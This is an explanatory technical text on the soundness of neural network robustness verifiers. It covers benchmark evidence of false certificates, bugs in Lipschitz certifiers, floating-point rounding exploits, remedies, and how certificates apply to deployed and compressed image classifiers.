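VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, checks the tools' results by comparing them. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a counterexample, the proof is wrong. But Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that this check can't catch a wrong proof if no other tool refutes it. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

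Comparing tools also misses errors in code they share. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in the library can lead both to the same false certificate.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids these problems by using networks with known counterexamples that attacks don't find, much like the narrow spike added to Network A. Zhou and colleagues built each network as follows:

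1. Draw 20 random inputs with 10 to 75 coordinates each, and assign each one of two classes at random.
2. For ten of the inputs, pick a random point near a corner of the box, where every coordinate has changed by 98% to 100% of ε. Assign this point the wrong class.
3. Train the network to misclassify these ten points but to withstand PGD attacks in all 20 boxes.
4. Attack the trained network with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each. Discard every planted counterexample whose box contains an error that these attacks can find.

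The ten inputs without a planted counterexample prevent developers from assuming that every certificate on the benchmark is false.

The two aims in step 3 conflict, and ordinary adversarial training produced no hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on up to 300 recent attack points per input instead of only the newest. They also limited the target margin in favour of the wrong class to 0.01, because attacks find larger errors more easily. On average, 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden with this limit, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

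The benchmark has 26 networks, and 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples remained after step 4. On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, with radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per input. The table shows how many false certificates the verifiers issued on the five networks that had any. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second is for splitting on the input box.

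| Network | Radius | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The errors on the pooling networks came from a bug in the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer takes the mean of a small patch of values, then moves the patch along by a fixed step. The library always treated the step as equal to the width of the patch, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a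 commercial solver.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates. But on the pooling and tanh networks they also certified none of the inputs without planted counterexamples, and neither supports the vision transformers, so this is weak evidence that they are sound on these networks. The results on plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks are more reassuring, because no tool issued a false certificate for any of the 137 hidden counterexamples there, even though the tools certified many of the other inputs. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test MN-BaB or OVAL, which produced most of the certified accuracies in the preceding sections.

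The benchmark can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input box and the bounds inside the network. On four small networks, the first false certificate appeared only after they shrank both by 26% to 50%. When they made the verifiers discard random branches during branch and bound, the benchmark detected the bug only at discard rates of 38% to 45%. The planted points lie in the outermost 2% of the radius, so a box that is 5% too small leaves them out. At these smaller reductions, the verifiers probably issued no false certificate because they couldn't complete the proof for the smaller box either.

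### Bugs in a much simpler certifier

A shorter program is easier to get right but can still contain serious errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier certifies an input if every margin is greater than Lε, where ε is a Euclidean radius and L is a Lipschitz bound (a limit on the margin's slope). It computes L by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

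The program estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescaling the result to length 1. To avoid division by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. When a layer's weights are very small, the length can be smaller than this number, and the estimated norm is then too low.

To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images correctly and robustly at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found errors within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

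The other bug appeared when all the class scores were equal. The program was supposed to leave only the winning class out of the comparison, but it left out every class with the winning score. With nothing left to compare, it issued a certificate for any radius, even though a tie is the least robust result possible.

The method also had a flaw that fixing the code would not remove. For any vector v, the ratio of the lengths of Mv and v is at most the spectral norm of M, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If M doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, its norm is 2. Starting from v = (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and so on, but a sound certifier needs a bound of at least 2.

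### Where rounding enters

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), numbers have 24 significant binary digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 therefore rounds back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1. In real arithmetic, both are 1.

Network E shows how this can invalidate a certificate. Its margin is

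m(x) = 7 − ReLU(ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

The original input is x = 3.5 and the radius is 1, so the box is [2.5, 4.5]. In real arithmetic, the margin is 7 − x, which is at least 2.5 in the box, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly certify this network.

But in float32, the first sum rounds to 100,000,000 for every x in the box up to 4 and to 100,000,008 for every larger x in the box. The computed margin is 7 at the original input and −1 at x = 4.2, so the network run in float32 misclassifies part of the box. In 64-bit arithmetic (float64), the same weights would classify the whole box correctly.

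The verifier of Network E does its own arithmetic correctly, but its proof is about a network that differs slightly from the one that runs. A verifier's own calculations can also go wrong. Tobler and colleagues show this with a network whose two scores are tx and −tx, where the weight t is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision. The margin changes at a rate of 2t, so a sound L must be at least 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸. Leino and colleagues' program returned L = 0, probably because the square of such a small number rounds to zero in float32. It therefore certified every output at every radius, although the predicted class changes at x = 0.

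Tobler and colleagues' own certifier gives L = 7.28 × 10⁻¹² for this network. This value comes from its square-root routine, which starts at 1 and here halves its estimate until the change is no more than 10⁻¹¹. The routine stops after 37 halvings, at 2⁻³⁷ ≈ 7.28 × 10⁻¹². The value is sound but about 10²⁶ times larger than necessary.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Rounding errors in trained networks are usually tiny, so an attack has to find inputs at the very edge of what the verifier certifies. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming:

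1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies, and dim it until the verifier only just does so. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image with almost the smallest margin.
3. Change small patches of this image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, and keep each change that lowers the margin computed by the real software. The attack succeeds if the margin becomes negative.

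They attacked 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on each of five implementations of convolution. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. All five implementations used the same weights, but the results varied widely because each one orders its calculations differently. The attack succeeded in 8 of 64 cases with matrix multiplication on a GPU, and in 32 of 64 with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster and less accurate.

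False certificates were harder to get from CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images at the edge of robustness. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network in which one score is a constant 10⁻⁷ and the other comes from a ReLU whose input never exceeds zero in real arithmetic. CROWN certified this network as robust, but rounding errors pushed the second score above 10⁻⁷ in all five software implementations.

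Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, adjusted the radius and left the test images unchanged. For each image, they first found an adversarial example, then ran the verifier with the radius set to the example's distance from the image. A sound verifier should never issue a certificate at that radius. But on an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming issued 1,531 certificates in 9,671 attempts (15.83%). The linear-bound verifier β-CROWN issued 53 in 2,078 attempts (2.6%) on a network with a single hidden neuron.

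Some of these successes may come from rounding in the computed distance rather than in the verifier. If the computed distance is slightly too small, an adversarial example counted as inside the certified radius may lie just outside it. Jin and colleagues tested this effect on linear classifiers, where a simple formula gives the exact radius. When they counted only cases where the true distance was certainly within the radius, the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks.

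### Ordinary images and manipulated weights

These attacks choose the image or the radius to exploit the rounding error, whereas published certified accuracies use unmodified test images and a radius fixed in advance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates under both conditions, on three networks certified by Tobler and colleagues' program.

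When the search could vary both the image and the radius, it found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard Euclidean radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), a PGD attack found no error for any certified test image. The attack could have missed some errors, but Murray also explains the result by pointing out that most certified images have margins that exceed Lε by far more than the rounding error, and that L itself usually overestimates how much the margin can change.

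Branch and bound tolerates less error because its bounds are closer to the true margin. Even so, rounding can produce a false certificate only if the sound bound is within the rounding error of zero. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the random search always succeeded when the margin it started from was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the relevant bounds on test images were spread evenly over a range of 1, about one image in a million would fall that close to zero. Rounding would then hardly ever change the certified accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images, whereas changing the random seed often shifts it by several tenths of a point. Programming errors are a greater threat to published results, since a single bug can affect every image.

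An attacker who controls the weights, however, can make the certifier issue false certificates. Murray made the same change as in Network E, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracting its effect in the output layer. This barely changed the Lipschitz bounds or the accuracy (98.33% instead of 98.40%). The certifier still certified 9,549 test images at the standard radius, but the attack now showed that at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

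Researchers had already fooled complete verifiers in this way. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that the verifier's arithmetic does not reveal. Murray also cites Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors that depend on the machine's precision or order of summation instead of the input. Such a network can behave well on the computer used to test it and badly on another. Anyone who relies on a certificate when deciding whether to accept a stranger's weights therefore has to account for rounding, even if it rarely affects honestly trained networks.

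### What the remedies guarantee

The remedies protect against different errors, and only some of them cover the network as it actually runs.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | none, unless it exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error | almost no extra computation |
| Outward rounding | the verifier's own arithmetic is sound | slower arithmetic, wider bounds |
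| Floating-point-aware verification | the certificate holds for a stated format and order of operations | can lose most certificates |
| Independently checked proofs | a certificate is valid even if the search for it had bugs | needs a verifier that writes proofs, and a correct checker |
| Formally verified certifier | the program meets its mathematical specification | hours of computation for some networks, few supported architectures |
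| Lipschitz certification with a rounding bound | the certificate holds for standard floating-point execution | loses 0.2 to 27 points of certified inputs |

Jia and Rinard warn that a **safety margin** does not give a guarantee, because the size of the error depends on the network. This applies both to verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, and to requiring a margin above some small threshold. The errors are usually small, but Jin and colleagues report that one can easily construct a linear classifier with an adversarial example inside the certified radius even after subtracting 0.1. On Network E, the rounding error can be as large as 4.

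**Outward rounding** uses interval arithmetic, as IBP does, but always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. In float32, the sum 100,000,000 + 1 becomes the interval [100,000,000, 100,000,008]. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves [0, 8], which contains the correct answer, 1. Applied to Network E, the method gives a margin between −1 and 7, so it issues no certificate. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of random linear classifiers this way, their attack stopped working altogether, but they did not test it on neural networks.

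On Network E, outward rounding also covers the running network, because the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and format. A network that runs with the Winograd algorithm or at lower precision may produce values outside the verifier's intervals. Verifying in exact rational arithmetic doesn't solve this, since the network would have to run exactly too. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. They also suggest restricting activations and weights each to multiples of a fixed step. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each output to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error.

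**Floating-point-aware verification** includes the network's own rounding in the bounds. ERAN, a verifier that uses the DeepPoly relaxation, adds an allowance for the rounding of each product, and these accumulate from layer to layer. Murray measured how this affected the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified by ERAN. Allowing for float32 rounding reduced this share from 97.09% to 96.73% on MNIST, but from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10. This lenient setting did not count all the rounding. In float64, the share did not fall for either ERAN or Murray's certifier.

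With **independently checked proofs**, the verifier finds a proof and a separate program checks it. For Network D, the proof consists of a split into s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0 and the multiplier β = ½ on the second branch. The checker has to confirm that the two branches cover the box and that both bounds are positive. Bugs in how the verifier finds the split or the multiplier therefore can't produce a false certificate. The proof grows with the number of branches. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are each tied to one underlying program, so they can't check the results of most other tools. Unless the checker also accounts for the network's rounding, the proof applies only to the network in real arithmetic.

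**A formally verified certifier** removes the need to check each result, because the proof covers the program. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a language whose compiler rejects code that it can't prove correct against a stated specification. They replaced the unsound norm estimate with Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM. Each step squares the spectral norm. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never below its spectral norm, so calculating this for the final matrix and taking one more square root for each step gives an upper bound on the original matrix's norm. For the matrix with norm 2 in the earlier example, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

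The certifier proved 95.74% of the MNIST test images robust at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for Leino and colleagues' unverified program. It calculates with exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, after which each image takes about 8 milliseconds. It supports only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors. The specification describes the network in real arithmetic, so the certifier could still issue false certificates for Murray's manipulated networks.

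**Murray's certifier** adds the missing allowance for the network's rounding. No Lipschitz bound can supply it, because the output of Network E jumps from 7 to −1 at x = 4 however close together the two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz bound for the network in real arithmetic and bounds the rounding error separately:

1. The computed margin at the original input differs from its real-arithmetic value by at most E₁.
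2. Moving anywhere within the radius changes the real-arithmetic margin by at most Lε.
3. The computed margin at the new input differs from its real-arithmetic value by at most E₂.

The certifier therefore issues a certificate only if

computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

For Network E, the computed margin is 7, L and ε are both 1, and the rounding error is at most 4 at any input in the box. The result is 7 − 1 − 4 − 4 = −2, so there is no certificate. The calculation also has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

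The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the standard radii. The next table shows the share of test images it certifies on honestly trained networks. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 to measure the rounding error at the original input and the size of the values inside the network. These measurements give smaller allowances than worst-case estimates do.

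| Network and Euclidean radius | Real arithmetic | float32 | float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have long input vectors and a small certified radius. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows only with the radius, so rounding takes up a much larger part of the margin. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture.

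Murray also computes the spectral norms in float64 with a proven limit on the error, which takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of many hours. The theorem prover Rocq has checked the mathematical theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python and could contain the kind of bugs that Tobler and colleagues found. The guarantee assumes that the network rounds the result of every operation to the nearest representable number, as the usual standard prescribes, so it doesn't cover special hardware operations that combine several steps. The certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

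## Relying on a certificate in a deployed system

A deployed network receives inputs that no test set contains. A certificate's guarantee for these inputs depends on when the verifier runs and on whether anyone has changed the network since then.

### What 64% says about the next input

The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% at radius 2/255. If the next input comes from the same distribution as the test images, there is about a 64% chance that the network classifies it correctly and that the same verifier, with the same time limit, can prove this for the whole box. (Sampling error adds about 0.9 points either way.)

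This is an expected rate and guarantees nothing about that particular input. Each of the 6,441 certificates covers a box around one test image. A new photograph lies inside one of these boxes only if it matches the test image to within two brightness levels in all 3,072 values, which practically never happens unless it is a copy.

The rate also may not hold if the inputs change, for example because a camera ages or the weather changes. In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) bound the average loss on the new inputs by the average loss on the old ones plus ρL, where ρ limits how far the inputs have moved on average and L limits how fast the loss changes as the input changes. They assume that the shift doesn't change the probability of each label at a given input.

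That assumption is not enough. Suppose half the old inputs lie at 0 and belong to class A, and half lie at 0.1 and belong to class B. A network that always answers A is wrong on half of them. Its output never changes, so their formula gives L = 0 and an error rate of at most 50% after any shift. But if all the new inputs lie at 0.1, the error rate is 100%. The proof fails because the correct label can differ between neighbouring inputs. Even a repaired bound would limit the average loss, not the certified accuracy, so the safest course is to label a sample of inputs from the deployed system and measure that accuracy again.

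### A stable prediction can be wrong

On a test set the labels are known, and the verifier skips every image that the network misclassifies. In operation the label is unknown, so the verifier can only try to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the predicted class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users easily mistake such a proof of stability for a proof of correctness. One of their examples is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so all its predictions can be certified even though most of them are wrong.

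The published figures for the MTL-IBP network don't show how often a certified prediction would be correct. The verifier certifies correct predictions on 64.41% of the test images. The network misclassifies another 21.18%, and the usual procedure doesn't check whether those wrong predictions are stable. If the verifier could also certify all of them, only 75% of the certified predictions (64.41/85.59) would be correct. Anyone who plans to act on certificates in a deployed system should measure this share beforehand by running the verifier on the misclassified test images too.

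An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Network A, with the margin 1.5 − |x|, predicts the first class between −1.5 and 1.5 and the other class outside that range. If an attacker changes x = 0 to x = 2.6, the box of radius 1 around the new input is [1.6, 3.6]. The network predicts the other class everywhere in this box, so the wrong prediction is certifiable.

But the attacker had to change the input by 2.6. If the change had been at most 1, the original input would have been in the box around the altered one, and a certificate for that box would have proved that the network gives both inputs the same answer. So a certificate computed in operation does show that no change within the radius has altered the prediction.

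Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers known to stay within the radius, but argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a practitioner can act on. This seems too pessimistic about certificates. It also seems to read too much into a missing certificate, which may only mean that the bounds are loose. For example, IBP certifies fewer than 1% of the test images on the MTL-IBP network.

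They also warn that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search for adversarial examples, and they recommend giving only trusted users access to the certificates. This helps as long as the attacker has no copy of the network to run a verifier on.

### Certifying on arrival or in advance

A system that certifies each input as it arrives works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and note the predicted class.
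2. Compute lower bounds on the margins between this class and all the others over the box.
3. If all the bounds are positive, pass on the prediction with its certificate. Otherwise, send the input to a fallback.

The bounds have to be quick to compute. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, while branch and bound can take many minutes. The bounds are therefore usually computed with IBP.

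Networks that IBP can verify, such as the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, are better suited to deployment. On a network trained with an unsound loss, IBP could certify too few inputs to be useful. Linear bounds can certify some of the inputs on which IBP fails, if there is time to compute them. Lipschitz networks are another option.

Alternatively, a developer can certify a fixed set of inputs before release. Branch and bound can then run for hours or days, and the developer can choose the network with the best accuracies under that verifier. At small radii, this is usually a network trained with an unsound loss, but the certificates are still valid.

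| | On arrival | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Time per input | milliseconds | minutes |
| Verifier | IBP, perhaps linear bounds | branch and bound |
| Training loss | IBP, or one close to it | whichever gives the best results |
| Correct label | unknown | known |
| Result for a new input | a proof of stability, or no proof | an expected rate |

Certificates computed in advance can apply to new inputs if their boxes cover every input the system will receive. This is conceivable for networks like those for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, but not for networks whose inputs are photographs.

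A developer can combine the two designs, but then has to measure the rate in advance with the same verifier that will run in operation. The 64.41% figure would be badly misleading for a system that runs only IBP.

### What to do with uncertified inputs

The system should treat an input without a certificate as undecided. The next step depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A program that sorts holiday photographs can use the prediction anyway. A vehicle could slow down and take another picture, and a medical system could refer the image to a doctor. If the decision can wait, a slower verifier may still find a proof.

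The fallback needs enough capacity for the inputs that IBP doesn't certify. The IBP-trained network classifies 67.49% of the test images correctly, and IBP certifies the correct prediction for 54.22%, so at least 13.27% of the images would go to the fallback. The 32.51% that are misclassified would go there too, unless IBP certifies the wrong prediction. Out of 1,000 inputs, the fallback would receive between 133 and 458.

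An attacker can increase this load without changing any predictions. Network A is robust at x = 0 with radius 1. If an attacker moves the input to 0.6, the prediction is still correct, but the new box [−0.4, 1.6] contains errors between 1.5 and 1.6, so no sound verifier can certify the new input. An input is certain to get a certificate after any change of up to ε only if it is robust at 2ε, so the certified share of inputs can be far lower under attack than on the test set.

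Attackers can also lower certified robustness by tampering with the training data. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, 2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the data lowered it by up to 95 percentage points. A system that sends uncertified inputs to a fallback should therefore be able to stop or slow down safely when the fallback is overloaded.

A system that withholds uncertified predictions never gives different answers to two inputs that differ by at most ε in every coordinate, though it may give no answer to one of them. Cullen and colleagues describe this property as the aim of global Lipschitz certification.

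### Changes that void or limit a certificate

Changing the network voids its certificate, even if the new network is just as robust. The certificate stays true if only the inputs change, but it may not cover the new inputs.

| Change | Effect on an existing certificate | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | void | verify the new weights |
| Pruning (removing weights or neurons) | void | verify the pruned network |
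| Quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) | void, unless a proof covers the rounding | verify the quantised network |
| Changed preprocessing | void, or valid for a different radius | include the preprocessing in the verified function |
| Other hardware or software | rounding may differ | a bound on the rounding error |
| Larger radius | doesn't apply | verify at the larger radius |
| Rotation, or a large change in brightness | usually doesn't apply | verify against that change separately |

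After pruning, each input needs a new check. Removing ReLU(x) from Network A leaves the margin 1.5 − ReLU(−x). At x = 0 the network is still robust, with the same smallest margin of 0.5. At x = 3, where the other class is correct, the original network was right throughout the box [2, 4]. The pruned network has a constant margin of 1.5 there, so its prediction is stable but wrong throughout the box.

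Sometimes a short argument shows that a certificate still holds after a network's parameters are rounded. Network A's margin is c − a₁ReLU(x) − a₂ReLU(−x). Rounding c, a₁ and a₂ to the nearest multiple of q changes each by at most q/2. On [−1, 1] at most one ReLU is active, and its value is at most 1, so the margin falls by at most q. The smallest margin was 0.5, so the network remains robust for any q below 0.5. In a deep network, the bounds on the rounding error accumulate from layer to layer and can soon exceed the margin.

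Preprocessing that rescales pixel values also rescales the certified radius. If a new step doubled the contrast, an existing certificate would cover half the original radius in the camera image.

The box also contains few of the changes that occur naturally. At radius 2/255, it excludes a copy of the image that is ten levels brighter. Rotating a 32-pixel-wide image by 5 degrees moves the details at its edge by about 1.4 pixels, so a pixel beside a sharp outline can change from black to white. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

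A developer can verify such changes separately. For brightness, they can put a linear layer in front of the network that adds the same amount t to every pixel, and then verify the network over the whole range of t. Splitting the input range is infeasible with 3,072 inputs, but it is practical here because only t varies. The certificate covers brightness changes alone, not brightness changes combined with separate changes to individual pixels.

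### Training for pruned and quantised versions

Devices with little memory often need a compressed network. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, propose a method called CACTUS that prepares a network for compression during training. For pruning, a training step goes as follows:

1. Make a copy of the current network and set a randomly chosen share of its weights, between 25% and 75%, to zero, starting with the smallest.
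2. Compute the ordinary loss and SABR's unsound loss for both the full network and the pruned copy.
3. Update the weights to reduce a weighted average of these losses.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so CACTUS trains with a substitute for quantisation. It uses gradient steps to search for the most harmful change to the weights, with no weight moving by more than η, and trains on the changed network. Rounding to multiples of q moves each weight by at most q/2, so the search region includes the quantised network if q is at most 2η. Xu and Singh prove that the loss at the worst change in the region is then at least as high as the quantised network's loss.

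This theorem requires the exact worst change, which a gradient search may miss, just as PGD may miss the worst input. Even the exact maximum wouldn't bound the quantised network's worst-case loss, because the theorem uses SABR's loss. The certificates come from running α,β-CROWN on the compressed networks.

The table shows natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. QA-IBP is an earlier method that adapts IBP training to networks with 8-bit integers.

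| Radius | Version | SABR | QA-IBP | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | uncompressed | 79.21%, 62.83% | 71.25%, 58.26% | 75.78%, 60.73% |
| | 16-bit floating point | 67.18%, 31.25% | – | 74.65%, 58.27% |
| | 8-bit integers | 68.28%, 17.86% | 64.47%, 56.90% | 71.24%, 58.33% |
| 8/255 | uncompressed | 52.38%, 35.13% | 36.78%, 22.53% | 51.27%, 32.65% |
| | 16-bit floating point | 45.35%, 12.11% | – | 48.16%, 31.89% |
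| | 8-bit integers | 42.18%, 1.12% | 32.57%, 20.75% | 49.38%, 28.81% |

At 2/255, 8-bit quantisation lowers certified accuracy by 45 points for the SABR network and by 2.4 points for the CACTUS network. Converting the SABR network to 16-bit floating point lowers its natural accuracy by 12 points, which is more than the loss with 8-bit integers. This is surprising because a 16-bit floating-point number normally keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.05%. Something other than rounding may have harmed the SABR network during the conversion.

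The collapse does not occur on every architecture either. An 8-bit ResNet-18 trained with SABR still has 41.23% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 44.78% for CACTUS. On TinyImageNet, the SABR-trained ResNet-18 loses only 2.2 points from 8-bit quantisation.

Pruning does less damage. At 2/255, removing the smallest 70% of the weights in each layer lowers SABR's certified accuracy from 62.83% to 57.27% but raises a CACTUS network's from 61.90% to 64.74% when that network was trained for pruning. At 8/255, the pruned SABR network reaches 31.73% and the pruned CACTUS network reaches 32.46%. That difference could be due to chance, since the standard deviations over three runs are above one point.

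Training for one kind of compression gives limited protection against another. At 8/255, the network trained for pruning drops from 34.76% to 21.64% when its weights become 8-bit integers, while a network trained for both drops from 31.87% to 27.51%. Training takes 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantisation, compared with 296 for SABR.

### Using the losses without a certificate

Certified-training losses can also help developers who never intend to run a verifier. PGD training is slow because each attack takes several gradient steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. But FGSM training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still withstands the one-step attack but PGD breaks it on almost every image.

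De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that penalising loose IBP bounds can prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to almost zero about halfway through FGSM training, but not when they used suitably tuned MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP losses. They also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that needs one network evaluation instead of the two needed for IBP. It passes only the interval widths through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the ReLUs. For Network A, it gives the margin a width of 4, compared with 2 under IBP.

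The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for a seven-layer network trained on a long schedule. N-FGSM is FGSM with random noise added first. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM for their attacks.

| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | IBP-certified, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 24/255 | IBP-certified, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 0% | 0.23% | 0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 0% | 11.47% | 0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 0% | 15.14% | 0% |
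| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 0% | 14.39% | 0.46% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 0% | 14.79% | 14.74% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 29.02% | 16.73% | 16.56% |

For the Exp-IBP network at 8/255, a developer can claim only that AutoAttack found no error on 38.44% of the test images. Using IBP bounds in the training loss doesn't certify the network, and De Palma and colleagues report no results for it from a verifier stronger than IBP.

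At 24/255, the network trained only on IBP has both the highest accuracy under attack and the most certificates, so a developer loses no adversarial accuracy here by choosing a network that IBP can verify. This doesn't hold on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where IBP training reaches 3.78% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius and training with ten-step PGD reaches 6.15%.

### What the international standard asks for

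The international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for providing evidence of robustness. It describes these methods as ending in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A certificate computed during operation fits this definition, which does not require the output to be correct.

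The draft that preceded it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), contains more specific requirements, although the wording was still open to change:

- Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property.
- A stability criterion must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability property.
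- A fair comparison between networks needs the same task, the same range of inputs and the same property to prove.

The draft also notes that guarantees for individual test inputs don't extend to other inputs, and that a stability criterion should establish whether the property holds within a whole domain, not on a specific set of examples. A certified accuracy of 64% on a test set would therefore not meet such a criterion for all the photographs a system might receive.

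### A model statement

A useful statement of a certificate lets someone else repeat the verification and see what it does not cover. The example below uses the counts for Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, but the network name and the details of the file and arithmetic are invented.

> This certificate applies to Classifier 2.3 (release file checksum 9f2c41), including its input scaling and batch normalisation statistics. MN-BaB checked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value of the original image, before scaling, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The attached log lists the verifier's version, settings and GPU. MN-BaB proved 6,441 images robust and correctly classified (64.41%), refuted 3,231 (32.31%) and left 328 undecided (3.28%). The certified accuracy counts undecided images as uncertified. The verifier used 32-bit floating point without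 outward rounding, but the proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding errors in the verifier or the running network. They also don't cover other images, larger changes, rotations, or retrained, pruned or quantised versions of the network.

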